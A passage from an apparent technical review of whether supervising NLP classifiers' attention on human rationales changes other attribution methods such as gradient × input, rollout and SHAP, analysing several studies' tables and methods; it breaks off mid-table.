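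Another set of results looks more favourable. For the middle training set, Jayaram and Allaway grouped the annotated test comments by features such as sarcasm or quotations, and gradient × input matched the annotators better after supervision in every group. However, these figures don't fit with those in the table. In the unsupervised model, gradient × input has a loss of .820 on comments that never mention the topic by name and .854 on the rest, so the overall loss should lie between those two. But in the table, the same model has a loss of .894 on new topics and 1.058 on rare ones, which would put the overall loss above .89. The two calculations must differ in a way the paper doesn't explain, so it's hard to know how much weight to give either.

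Supervision seems to have changed attention enough for a useful test, even though the change was only 3 to 5%. When NLP researchers rated how well the words with the most attention fitted the predicted stance, on a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 0.18 to 1.12 with supervision. The loss covers every word in a comment, while the raters saw only the most prominent ones, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in the top-ranked words. The rating is rather uncertain because it covers only 40 comments and the two raters of each agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha of .32).

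Jayaram and Allaway also masked increasing shares of each comment, beginning with the words that an attribution ranked highest, and averaged the classifier's F1 over the whole process. A lower average means that the attribution found the words that mattered sooner:

| Order of masking | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .358 | .353 |
| Gradient × input | .326 | .285 |
| Attention | .299 | .264 |

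Gradient × input beat random masking by .032 before supervision and by .068 after it, while attention's lead grew from .059 to .089. If these differences hold up in more runs, supervision made the model depend more on the words that each method ranks highest, or made both methods better at finding the words it depends on. Ferreira and colleagues saw neither change, and supervising all the layers could explain the difference. But the test doesn't show that annotators marked these words, and Jayaram and Allaway don't report how much its results vary between seeds.

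So the results on stance detection don't clearly show that gradient × input follows attention toward the rationales. They are also much less precise than the results on sentiment, and are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

### What about integrated gradients?

None of these studies compared integrated gradients on models with and without attention supervision. Qureshi and colleagues used integrated gradients, but without a baseline that lacked attention supervision. Jayaram and Allaway cite a 2019 toxicity classifier by Liu and Avci, but its training guided integrated gradients directly, so a better match with the training target wouldn't show that integrated gradients follows attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, and those results appear later.

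Gradient × input can't replace integrated gradients because, as the first section showed, it assigns no attribution where the output is flat. Take a simplified model whose output is the sum of the words' contributions, capped at 1. Before supervision, "Spielberg" contributes 1.5 and "moving" 0.5, and supervision swaps these values. The sum is 2 in both cases, which is above the cap, so gradient × input gives both words zero before and after supervision.

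With a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients attribution for "Spielberg" falls from .75 to .25 after supervision, and the attribution for "moving" rises from .25 to .75. If an annotator marked "moving", integrated gradients would match the annotation clearly better after supervision, while gradient × input would stay the same.

Sentiment models with an F1 above 90 are often very confident, so nearly flat outputs could be one reason gradient × input scored at chance on SST. However, if supervision leaves a model's function almost unchanged, as the DecompX results suggest, we would expect integrated gradients to stay roughly the same, though this is still untested.

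### Can supervised attention become faithful?

The best opposing evidence comes from *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019). Its classifier, an LSTM with one attention layer, predicts how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the relation is negative and the rationale is "hurt". The paper compares the supervised model's attention with a second measure of word importance, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues scored only attention on their supervised model.

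They call that measure a simple version of LIME, but it is really occlusion, which masks each word in turn. The most influential word is the one whose masking lowers the model's confidence most. They then rank the words by attention and count how many they must check before they reach the most influential one. A second metric adds up the attention on the words ranked above it. Random attention should score about .5 on this metric.

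One of their datasets, GoodFor/BadFor, has rationales that average fewer than two words. For correct predictions, supervision reduced the number of words to check from 8.46 to 2.02, and the attention above the most influential word from .78 to .10. Training with just 100 rationales gave nearly the same result. Accuracy at telling "good for" from "bad for" also rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

This is a large improvement in agreement between attention and occlusion, but it doesn't show which of them changed. The model may have begun to depend more on rationale words, or attention may have shifted to words the model already depended on. The unsupervised results favour the second possibility. On average, it took 8.00 words to reach the rationale and 8.46 to reach the most influential word, as we would expect if these were usually the same word. They could also be different words that ranked about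 equally low. Counting how often the most influential word belongs to the rationale, with and without supervision, would separate these two explanations. The gain in accuracy shows that the model's function did change, so attention and the model's dependence on rationale words may both have changed.

The unsupervised attention may also look worse than it was. It often fell on the target of the relation, such as "Medicare". But Zhong and colleagues had already replaced the words for the relation's two parties with general-purpose vectors, so masking them may have had little further effect on the model. Occlusion would then rarely identify those words as important, even if the model partly relied on their positions.

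Their other dataset, MPQA, consists mostly of news text and has longer rationales, averaging more than four words. In about 700 comparisons, crowd workers preferred the supervised attention 34.7% of the time and the unsupervised attention 18.0%, with the rest tied. Yet supervised attention was worse than random at identifying the word that most influenced the prediction. It took an average of 17 words, in order of attention, to reach that word, and the words above it received .688 of the attention.

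Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long rationales are the cause. In one sentence, the annotator marked "dissatisfaction over", and the training target gives both words equal attention, although the model probably doesn't need "over" to recognise a negative attitude. This could explain why attention is somewhat diluted, but it seems a weaker explanation for why 16 other words rank above the most influential one, since most rationales are only a few words long. More likely, the most influential word was often outside the rationale, and training moved attention away from it.

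## What training does make the other attributions move?

Top-layer attention is easy to guide because training can change it without changing much else. Rollout and gradient × input should be harder to change in isolation, since both depend on the whole network. But as the previous section showed, neither improved much even on its own target when Ferreira and colleagues guided it with the ordinary joint loss. They therefore had to find a way to guide these methods effectively before they could study how that guidance affects other attributions.

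### Why joint training falls short

They began by training models on the explanation loss alone, with no labels. (The explanation loss is the added term in the training loss, whichever attribution it guides.) This showed roughly how low each explanation loss could go. The last column below gives the results of constrained training, a stricter method described in the next part:

| Guided attribution | Explanation loss only | Joint | Constrained |
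|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .030 | .040 | .034 |
| Rollout | .032 | .064 | .033 |
| Gradient × input | .349 | .432 | .358 |

The values for gradient × input are higher because its loss can't fall to zero when more than one word is marked. The target is 1 for every marked word, but the scores are scaled so that their squares sum to one. If two marked words score equally, each can reach only .71.

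Joint training left rollout's explanation loss at .064, twice the minimum of .032. Ferreira and colleagues used λ = 1 for rollout, so reaching the minimum would lower the total loss by only .032. If doing so raised the classification loss by more than that, the total would increase. They also chose λ based on classification loss, which favours settings that leave the explanation loss high.

They then varied λ from 0 to 100, with five runs per value. With a large enough λ, the explanation loss fell close to its minimum for both attention and rollout, but rollout needed a much larger λ. The classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell, and it rose more for rollout. Gradient × input behaved similarly.

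Rollout is hard to change because, as the previous section explained, the top layer has almost no influence on its ranking. To change rollout, training has to change which words the lower layers attend to, and every later step of the computation depends on those layers.

Attention also had a technical advantage. Before computing the explanation loss, Ferreira and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by 100 and applied softmax, which greatly exaggerates small differences. In a 20-word text, for example, two marked words might get attention of .095 each and the other 18 words .045 each. The unmarked words would have 81% of the attention before this step and 6% after it. The loss would then be close to zero even though the model still attends mostly to unmarked words. Rollout had no such step, so the difference between the two methods' results may only partly reflect the difference between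 using a single layer and using the whole network.

### Constrained training

Constrained training replaces the fixed trade-off with a requirement:

minimise L_class subject to L_expl ≤ b

The bound b is close to the lowest explanation loss that the researchers could reach. They handle the requirement by Lagrangian relaxation, which turns it back into a single quantity:

L_class + μ · (L_expl − b)

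The multiplier μ looks like λ, but it changes during training. In the standard version of the method, μ grows while the explanation loss is above b and shrinks toward zero once the loss is below b. Training therefore can't settle on a model that classifies well but keeps its explanation loss above b, since the penalty would keep growing.

Ferreira and colleagues set b for the training texts at about 1.5 times the lowest loss they had reached. For each model, they kept the version with the lowest classification loss among those whose explanation loss on validation texts was within 10% of the bound for those texts. None of the jointly trained models met the 10% requirement.

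The table shows the average plausibility AUC on SST over 15 runs:

| Constrained attribution | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX, with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Constraining attention more strongly in the top layer raised attention's AUC by 52 points, while gradient × input gained less than one point and DecompX lost about one. ALTI gained nine points, but its calculation includes the layer that training changed.

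Constraining rollout raised plausibility for every attribution method in the table. The 17-point gain for gradient × input is the most informative, because that method depends only on the model's function. ALTI and DecompX use the network's attention weights, as rollout does, so part of their gain could come from that overlap. Plausibility also rose throughout the network's layers.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar texts. On the short Yelp-50 reviews, gradient × input rose from 51.5 to 58.8 and DecompX from 59.5 to 65.5. On the long film reviews in Movies, gradient × input rose only from 58.1 to 59.3, even though rollout itself gained 13 points.

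Guidance through gradient × input had a narrower effect. On SST, DecompX with the classifier head gained 2.8 points, against 30.8 for gradient × input, and its average precision hardly changed (59.8 to 60.4). On Yelp-50, DecompX's AUC was 59.2, slightly below the 59.5 of unsupervised models. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that both kinds of whole-network guidance affect all the attributions they tested. That is true of the SST averages, but the evidence is much weaker for gradient × input than for rollout. The effect may be narrower partly because a gradient describes only the function's slope at a single point. Training may be able to reshape slopes around the training sentences without much changing how the model responds when a word is missing.

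When models were trained on the explanation loss alone, with rollout guidance and no labels, gradient × input reached 72.9 and DecompX 77.1, slightly higher than in the constrained models. These models never learned to classify sentiment, so their outputs were useless as labels, but the rollout loss was enough to make those outputs depend more on rationale words.

### What does it cost?

The constrained models also had to classify, and here whole-network guidance was expensive. The table gives macro F1, with the test sets in order of average length:

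| Test set | Tokens per text | Unsupervised | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 25 | 94.36 | 94.45 | 91.11 | 91.59 |
| Amazon | 107 | 83.89 | 83.38 | 81.44 | 79.95 |
| Yelp | 168 | 94.41 | 94.52 | 92.40 | 88.99 |
| IMDB | 288 | 91.20 | 90.65 | 89.19 | 83.35 |
| Movies | 786 | 91.01 | 90.59 | 89.56 | 75.80 |

With rollout, F1 on the SST test set fell by 3.3 points, far more than chance would explain. Since F1 had been above 94, errors rose by more than half. Constrained attention caused no such drop on SST, but it also lost the benefit of joint attention supervision on Movies, where joint training had reached 93.10.

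Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that classification got worse on out-of-domain data, where rationale training is supposed to help. For rollout, however, performance fell most on SST itself and least on Movies, where the 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. These models seem to classify somewhat worse in general, with no extra drop on unfamiliar texts.

Gradient × input shows the opposite pattern. Its losses grow with text length, from 2.8 points on SST to 15.2 on Movies. Subject matter probably doesn't explain this, because both datasets consist of film reviews. The models were trained on single sentences, and constraining slopes on those may do little to control the models' behavior on a text thirty times as long.

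### Is relying on rationale words the problem?

One explanation for the lower F1 is that human rationales leave out words the classifier needs. In "dull plot but moving", an annotator might mark only "moving", although readers use "but" to tell which half of the phrase matters more. A model that learned to ignore "but" would sometimes choose the wrong label. Carton and colleagues found that rationales alone are often not sufficient for RoBERTa, which supports this explanation.

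The other explanation is that the constraint makes training harder, whatever words it favours. This probably accounts for much of the drop in performance with gradient × input. Its explanation loss already contains a gradient, which training must differentiate again. Ferreira and colleagues report that only about one run in three reduced both losses, so they trained extra models until they had 15 successful ones. Even among these, F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15.1. If dependence on rationale words were the whole problem, all 15 should do about equally badly, because they had met nearly the same requirement on SST.

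The rollout results were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 on the SST test set, so the drop in F1 there seems systematic. Constrained training in general can't be the cause, because constrained attention left F1 on SST unchanged.

But that doesn't prove that missing words are the explanation. The rollout target also requires equal weight on every marked word, so "utterly" should count as much as "dull". And it restricts what the lower layers can attend to, which could damage the ability to use context that the model learned in pre-training. The model might then misread a sentence even if the marked words contained all the necessary information.

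Ferreira and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. One could train an ordinary classifier on texts reduced to their marked words. If it scored about 94 on similarly reduced SST sentences, missing words probably would not explain the drop to 91.

They checked whether plausibility predicted performance across individual models and found no clear relationship. Models with higher DecompX plausibility on SST did neither better nor worse on Movies. This is some evidence against a simple positive or negative link, though models trained the same way may differ too little in plausibility for a link to show.

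The bound on explanation loss was also deliberately extreme. Ferreira and colleagues suggest asking how much additional plausibility is desirable, but their constrained models all have explanation losses close to the minimum. A looser bound might move the other attributions partway with much smaller drawbacks, or it might leave them where they were, as joint training did.

### Reducing the mixing instead

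According to the second section, attention can change while other attributions stay the same because hidden states mix information from many words. Reducing this mixing should therefore make attention agree more closely with other attributions, even without human rationales.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making an LSTM's hidden states less similar. Their Diversity LSTM adds conicity, a measure of how similar a text's hidden states are, to the training loss. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each hidden state that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM lowered conicity from .69 to .08, about the level of random vectors.

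They then compared attention with gradients and integrated gradients, neither of which was used in the training loss. The third section gives the SST results. On Yelp, the correlation between attention and integrated gradients rose from .40 to .79, and on pairs of possibly equivalent questions it rose from −.06 to .21. For both methods, agreement increased on 13 of the 14 tasks. The exception was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the correlation with integrated gradients fell from .38 to .26.

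Any loss of accuracy was usually small. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on SST and 1.0 on IMDB, and rose by 1.6 on the anaemia records. The largest fall was 4.9 points, on questions about CNN news articles.

This is good evidence that reducing the mixing makes attention and gradients agree more, but it doesn't show whether the gradients changed. Attention certainly changed, with the share on punctuation falling from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp. The gradients may already have favoured more sensible words, but Mohankumar and colleagues didn't score them against human rationales. As noted in the second section, some correlation is also almost automatic in a model with little mixing.

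A separate test avoids that problem. It uses a second model, trained to select a short set of words from which the classifier can still predict the label. On SST, the share of attention on the selected words rose from .35 to .62, even though the selections shrank from 24% to 17.5% of the text. Attention therefore became a better guide to which words were enough for the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder aim for a similar result by keeping each hidden state close to its own word. One version penalises the squared distance between the hidden state and the word's vector. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict both those words and the label, which encourages it to retain information about individual words. They treat it as a good sign if predictions become more sensitive to changes in attention. This test differs from measuring agreement with another attribution, though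 less mixing of information between words should improve results on both.

Combining these methods with attention supervision would be a natural next step. In the second section's three-word example, supervision changed the words' contributions only when mixing was incomplete. If real networks behave similarly, supervising the top layer of a model with little mixing might change gradients too, perhaps without the drawbacks of constraining rollout.

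### Training on the model's outputs

A loss can also depend on how the model's predictions change when words are missing. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) does this without human rationales. It uses trainable weights to combine attention across features, heads and layers into one score per word. One loss rewards high comprehensiveness and another rewards low sufficiency. A third, for simulatability, trains a second model to copy the first model's predictions using the first model's word scores, then adjusts those scores to improve the copying.

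The comprehensiveness loss can fall in two ways. Attention may shift toward the words that already matter to the model's prediction, or the model may come to depend more on the words with the highest attention scores. Only the second would change LIME or SHAP scores. Training with this loss lowered accuracy on IMDB from 95.4% to 93.1%, so the model's predictions changed, but the drop doesn't show which words the model came to depend on.

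The simulatability loss lowered accuracy on IMDB by only 0.4 points. Attention trained with this loss, without human rationales, had a plausibility AUC of .78 on film reviews that had human rationales for comparison, while ordinary attention from the last layer had .61. Xie and colleagues also scored LIME (.58), gradient × input (.53) and integrated gradients (.51) as competing methods, but they don't compare these scores before and after training, so we can't tell whether training raised them too.

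*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) does use human rationales. A separate network, the extractor, scores the words of a text and selects the top-scoring share. Because each word is either selected or not, this step has no useful gradient, so *REFER* estimates one to train the extractor and the classifier together. The loss rewards correct labels, agreement with the human rationale, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

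They tested it on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the second. The table compares the system without and with the three losses that concern explanations:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.47 | 90.33 |
| AUPRC of the selected words | .211 | .869 |
| Comprehensiveness | .243 | .329 |
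| Sufficiency | .205 | .059 |

The extractor learned to find the words annotators marked, with almost no loss in accuracy. Unlike rollout guidance, this method doesn't restrict the classifier's attention, and a separate network can learn to find them without changing how the classifier works.

Much of the improvement in comprehensiveness and sufficiency could come from the extractor selecting better words, with little change in how much the classifier relies on them. Without the explanation losses, the extractor had little reason to select useful words. The results for incorrect predictions also suggest that the extractor can agree with the annotators while selecting words that the classifier relies on less. When the classifier chose the wrong label, the extractor still matched the annotators fairly well (a token F1 of .70, against .80 for correct predictions), but sufficiency was three times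 worse.

In their main results, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini use integrated gradients only as a competing method. They could also compute it on the classifier trained with and without the explanation losses, and score both sets of attributions against the human rationales. This would show whether the classifier's own use of words had moved toward the rationales.

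## Do SHAP attributions follow, and do they register a change in behaviour?

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied SHAP to classifiers trained with and without attention supervision. SHAP scores depend only on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, so they should move toward the rationales only if supervision changes that response.

They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later and usually more accurate model, on four datasets: full-length film reviews, SST, the hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain, and the *New York Times* comments for which Jayaram and Allaway had collected rationales. The training sets ranged from 100 texts to all the available data, with three random seeds for each. They supervised the final layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over its heads. They also tried attention rollout with BERT, which didn't significantly change the results. This fits the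 previous section, where rollout hardly changed under an ordinary joint loss.

They compared five attention losses. Three are the mean absolute error, mean squared error and KL divergence from the first section. The other two are attention mass, which adds up the attention on unmarked words, and order loss, which penalises a model for giving an unmarked word more attention than a marked one. They rescaled each loss so that λ = 1 would make it as large as the classification loss in an untrained model. Then they searched for the λ and learning rate that gave the highest F1 on validation texts.

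For each trained model, they computed SHAP scores for the predicted label on 100 test texts (21 for the stance comments) and measured the scores' plausibility AUC. They repeated this with random words as the training target, the control from the first section.

### Changes in attention and in SHAP

The clearest results are for BERT trained on all 6,541 SST sentences. Without supervision, attention had an AUC of .49 and SHAP had .64. With supervision, the AUCs were:

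| Attention loss | Attention, human rationales | SHAP, human rationales | Attention, random words | SHAP, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | .74 | .62 | .53 | .62 |
| KL divergence | .83 | .61 | .59 | .61 |
| Mean absolute error | .83 | .61 | .54 | .61 |
| Mean squared error | .77 | .60 | .53 | .61 |
| Order loss | .77 | .61 | .53 | .62 |

Training attention on human rationales raised its AUC by .25 to .34, while SHAP's AUC fell by .02 to .04. SHAP's AUC fell by about the same amount when attention was trained on random words instead, so the annotators' choice of words had no visible effect on it.

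Herrewijnen and colleagues don't report how much SHAP's AUC varied between seeds here. In a later experiment with BERT, the standard deviation was mostly between .01 and .04. If it was .02 here, the difference between the averages of two groups of three runs has a standard error of about .016, so the small falls could be chance. A rise anywhere near as large as attention's would still have been obvious. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient × input, but that method scored at chance on SST even before supervision, so it may have been too noisy to detect a shift. That's harder to argue for SHAP, which started well above chance.

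The film reviews are a much weaker test, because supervision hardly changed BERT's attention. With all 1,472 training reviews, attention's AUC was .64 without supervision and .63 to .70 with it, while SHAP's was .61 without and .58 to .62 with. Supervision probably had little effect partly because the softmax target is so weak here. An average review has 489 tokens, and annotators marked 33 of them. The target gives those 33 tokens only 16% of the attention, compared with 7% if attention were spread equally over all tokens. On SST, where annotators marked 10 of 22 tokens, the target gives the marked tokens 69%.

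The choice of λ may also have contributed. The search selected λ for accurate classification, regardless of whether attention learned the rationales. For mean squared error on the full set of film reviews, the selected λ was .10, the lowest value allowed, and attention's AUC was .63. KL divergence had the largest λ of the five losses (11.2) and the highest AUC (.70).

We can learn even less from the stance results. With all 519 training comments, BERT's F1 was between .38 and .57 on a task with two labels, where guessing would give about .50. We shouldn't expect any attribution method to pick out the right words when the model hasn't learned the task.

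SHAP's AUC rose clearly in one case, DeBERTa trained on all of HateXplain. It was .57 without supervision, .68 to .75 with human rationales and .65 to .74 with random words. The rise is not good evidence that SHAP follows attention, because human rationales beat random words by only .02 on average, so nearly all of it must have another cause. One possible cause is the learning rate, since the search chose quite different rates for the supervised and unsupervised models.

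Some of the DeBERTa figures also look unreliable. On SST and the stance comments, SHAP's AUC is identical for human rationales and random words in all 35 comparisons, even though attention's AUC differs in most of them. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places every time. The appendix also prints the same table for BERT on HateXplain as for BERT on SST, so one of them must be wrong. The figures probably belong to SST, because the F1 scores are about .9.

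### Why does SHAP's AUC rise with accuracy?

Herrewijnen and colleagues also calculated Spearman rank correlations across BERT models with different losses and training-set sizes. These are the values for models trained on human rationales:

| | Film reviews | SST | HateXplain | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's AUC and F1 | .9 | .7 | .6 | −.1 |
| SHAP's AUC and attention's AUC | .7 | .1 | .7 | .0 |

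The paper concludes that the AUCs of attention and SHAP don't correlate, but this holds for only two of the four datasets. On the film reviews, both AUCs rise with the size of the training set, and holding that size constant reduces their correlation from .7 to about .3. On HateXplain, the same adjustment leaves a correlation of about .6 for human rationales and .2 for random words, so SHAP may follow attention to some extent there. This evidence is weak because it comes from only about 20 combinations of loss and training-set size. The direct comparison on SST is more informative.

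SHAP's AUC correlates with F1 partly because the researchers computed SHAP scores for the label the model predicted. Suppose a model wrongly labels "the plot is utterly dull" as positive. "Dull" counts against that label, so it gets a negative SHAP score and ranks near the bottom, although the annotator marked it. If the model had predicted "negative", the same dependence on "dull" would have put the word near the top.

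For example, suppose the AUC averages .65 on texts that a model classifies correctly and .35 on the rest. At 60% accuracy the overall average is .53, and at 90% it is .62. SHAP's AUC can therefore rise with accuracy even if the model's dependence on each word stays similar.

Without supervision, BERT trained on 500 film reviews had an F1 of .74 and a SHAP AUC of .53. Supervising its attention with human rationales, using KL divergence, raised these to .92 and .62. Supervising it with random words raised them to .92 and .60, so a comparison without this control could easily give the false impression that SHAP had followed attention toward the annotators' words.

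### Why would random words help?

Random words improved classification in many other setups too. The table shows the F1 scores of BERT models trained on film reviews and tested on either film reviews or Yelp reviews of businesses. The supervised figures are averages over the five losses.

| Training reviews | Test reviews | Unsupervised | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Film | .74 | .89 | .87 |
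| 500 | Yelp | .53 | .76 | .74 |
| 1,472 | Film | .92 | .93 | .91 |
| 1,472 | Yelp | .79 | .80 | .79 |

With 500 reviews, supervision seems to help a lot, but using random words as the target provides most of the benefit. With all the reviews, neither target makes much difference.

An earlier experiment used a target that seems even less helpful. In *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) reversed the annotators' marks and trained BERT to attend to every word they had left out. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this thesis among the work that reports better performance after training models to disregard informative words.

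They suggest that the attention loss adds noise to training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that no word could predict them. A model could then reduce its classification loss on the training texts only by memorising each text's label. The unsupervised BERT model began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The supervised models did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same whether their attention was trained on human rationales or random words.

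This supports the idea that attention supervision slows memorisation, whatever the target. It's less clear that noise is the reason. A second loss also competes with the first for the same parameters, which could slow memorisation even if the target were perfectly predictable. Learning rates may matter too. For DeBERTa trained on 500 film reviews, the search had chosen .00004 without supervision and .00002 with mean absolute error. If the runs with shuffled labels used the same rates, the lower rate alone would have delayed overfitting.

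The random target seems to be noise for the model, because nothing in a text indicates which words the researchers drew. They avoided rationale words where they could, so a model that had learned to give those words less attention would have an attention AUC below .5. DeBERTa's AUC was almost always .50, as we'd expect if its attention was roughly equal across words or fell on them at random.

Herrewijnen and colleagues found that a separate baseline, which rewards equal attention directly, performed about as well as no supervision. Its loss may have had almost no effect on training, because every DeBERTa score for this baseline in the planted-cue experiment below is identical to the score for no supervision. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that unpredictability matters more than spreading attention out.

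Some of the apparent benefit on small training sets probably comes from weak baselines. For unsupervised BERT trained on 100 SST sentences, the search gave a learning rate of .0000001, 400 times lower than the rate for attention mass. The unsupervised model had barely trained, so comparing its F1 of .55 with the supervised models' .72 (human rationales) and .73 (random words) isn't fair. Comparing human rationales with random words avoids this problem if both used the same settings, and the appendix lists only one group of settings for each loss.

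Human rationales were clearly better than random words in some cases. When DeBERTa was trained on 500 HateXplain posts, four of the five losses gave an F1 of .69 to .71 with human rationales and .45 to .64 with random words. Both groups had the extra loss, so any noise it added can't explain the difference.

The control also matters for studies that compare supervised models only with unsupervised ones. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured the effect of attention supervision on six datasets and four models. The gains varied between tasks and models, although BERT did better on topics absent from its training data. Such a gain could come from the rationales or from the extra loss, and finding out which requires training attention on a second target.

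### The planted cue

In ordinary reviews, nobody knows which words a model should depend on. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore planted a spurious cue in 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in some positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in some negative ones. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of the training reviews.

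They tested each model on reviews with the cue intact, with the cue flipped, and with their original punctuation. A model that follows only the punctuation gets an F1 of 1 when the cue is intact and 0 when it is flipped. A model that ignores the punctuation should do about equally well on all three. These are the results for BERT, using mean squared error for the two supervised conditions:

| Reviews altered | Supervision | F1, cue intact | F1, cue flipped | F1, original punctuation | SHAP's AUC |
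|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 1.00 | .07 | .89 | .59 |
| 25% | Human rationales | 1.00 | .27 | .90 | .58 |
| 25% | Random words | 1.00 | .09 | .86 | .56 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | .00 | .55 | .54 |
| 75% | Human rationales | 1.00 | .01 | .83 | .55 |
| 75% | Random words | 1.00 | .00 | .57 | .52 |

With 25% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised BERT's F1 on flipped reviews from .07 to .27. The supervised model labelled roughly 27 of every 100 flipped reviews correctly, compared with 7 for the unsupervised model. It still followed the punctuation most of the time and did far worse than guessing. The result also depended on the loss, as attention mass reached .23 but the other three losses gave only .07 to .11, close to the unsupervised model.

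With 75% altered, every model followed the cue almost perfectly when it was present. But on reviews with their original punctuation, supervision on human rationales raised F1 from .55 to .83 when the loss was mean squared error, and to an average of .77 across the five losses, compared with an average of .60 for supervision on random words. Human rationales apparently helped BERT learn to use the language of the reviews, although it still followed the cue over that language when both were present.

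The human rationales and the random target both excluded exclamation and question marks, so neither rewarded attention to the cue. Only the human rationales helped consistently, which suggests that the choice of words matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues also found that larger λ values improved F1 on flipped reviews when the target was human rationales. Because the benefit grew with the strength of supervision, it is less likely to be an accident of a few training runs.

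The evidence from DeBERTa is weaker. With 25% of the reviews altered and mean absolute error as the loss, F1 on flipped reviews was .51 without supervision, .73 with human rationales and .52 with random words. The reported standard deviations are .26 without supervision and .24 with human rationales, so with three seeds each, the .22 gain from human rationales is only about 1.1 standard errors. With order loss, random words did slightly better than human rationales (.74 against .71).

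The standard deviations for models trained on human rationales are also identical across the three shares of altered reviews, for both BERT and DeBERTa. They can't all be correct, so it's hard to say how much any one of these results would vary in new runs. The case for BERT rests more on the fact that human rationales repeatedly did better than random words across different losses and shares.

### Why might SHAP's AUC miss the change?

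BERT's behaviour changed, but SHAP's match with the rationales didn't improve. With 25% of the reviews altered, SHAP's AUC was .59 without supervision and .57 to .59 with human rationales, depending on the loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that supervision changes the decision process only subtly, that SHAP can't detect small changes, or both.

Another possibility is that the SHAP scores did change and the AUC hid it. The AUC compares marked words with unmarked words, and a cue mark is just one more unmarked item in a long review. Suppose a review has 300 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word, and annotators marked 60 of them. There are 60 × 240 = 14,400 pairs of a marked and an unmarked word, and a given cue mark appears in only 60 of them. If that mark drops from the top of the SHAP ranking to the bottom, the AUC rises by

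60 / 14,400 = 1/240 ≈ .004

If the review has fifteen cue marks and all of them drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC rises by 15/240, or about .06, which is the most the cue marks alone could add. The film reviews in the experiment average 456 unmarked tokens, so the same fifteen marks could add at most about .03 there.

The likely change is much smaller. Supervision changed BERT's label on about 20% of flipped reviews. If all fifteen marks dropped from top to bottom in a fifth of the reviews and stayed in place in the rest, the average AUC would rise by less than .01. Variation between seeds could easily hide a rise that small.

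A cue can also lose half its influence without changing the ranking. Suppose each of the fifteen marks has a SHAP score of .04 before supervision and .02 after, while the strongest sentiment word scores .015 both times. The marks' combined contribution falls from .60 to .30, but they still rank above every sentiment word, so the AUC stays the same.

In the unsupervised models, SHAP's AUC changed little even when performance fell sharply. When the share of altered reviews rose from 25% to 75%, BERT's F1 on reviews with original punctuation fell from .89 to .55, while SHAP's AUC fell only from .59 to .54.

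What the SHAP scores show also depends on which of the three test sets they came from, which Herrewijnen and colleagues don't specify. Reviews with their original punctuation contain no planted cue for SHAP to detect. On flipped reviews, the predicted label is usually wrong, so words that express the true sentiment should count against that label and push the AUC below .5. The reported values are above .5, which suggests that the scores came from one of the other two sets.

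The change in the model's behaviour on flipped reviews was almost certain to affect the SHAP scores, because a text's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and its output with no words. If supervision changes the output for a flipped review, the scores must change too, unless the output with no words shifts by the same amount.

The direct check would be to add up the scores of the exclamation and question marks in each flipped review and compare the totals for supervised and unsupervised models. If BERT depends less on the punctuation after supervision, the marks should contribute less to the label they point to, even if the AUC hardly changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't report these scores.

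## What do agreement and disagreement show about the words a model relies on?

Attention supervision can change a classifier's input–output function without making it rely more on rationale words. It can also make the model rely more on those words without weakening its reliance on a spurious cue. Take the second section's review, "Spielberg film moving", and suppose that the model simply adds up one contribution per word, so that SHAP and integrated gradients return exactly these contributions. Here are three ways in which supervision might change them:

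| | Spielberg | film | moving | Plausibility AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervision | 3 | 0 | 1 | .5 |
| Only an unrelated word changes | 3 | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| Reliance on the rationale rises | 3 | 0 | 2 | .5 |
| Reliance on the cue falls | 2 | 0 | 1 | .5 |

The scores of the individual words change but their ranking doesn't, so the AUC stays at .5. An unchanged plausibility score therefore doesn't show that the function, or even the model's reliance on the rationale, stayed the same.

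Relying more on the rationale may not prevent mistakes either. If "moving" contributes 2 and "dull" contributes −2, "Spielberg film dull" still gets a logit of 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and the model classifies it as positive.

### Four patterns of results

A comparison of supervised and unsupervised models can produce four broad patterns:

| After supervision | Input–output function | Reliance on rationale words | Reliance on a spurious cue |
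|---|---|---|---|
| Only attention moves, and predictions stay the same | Little or no change on the texts tested | No sign of an increase | No sign of a decrease |
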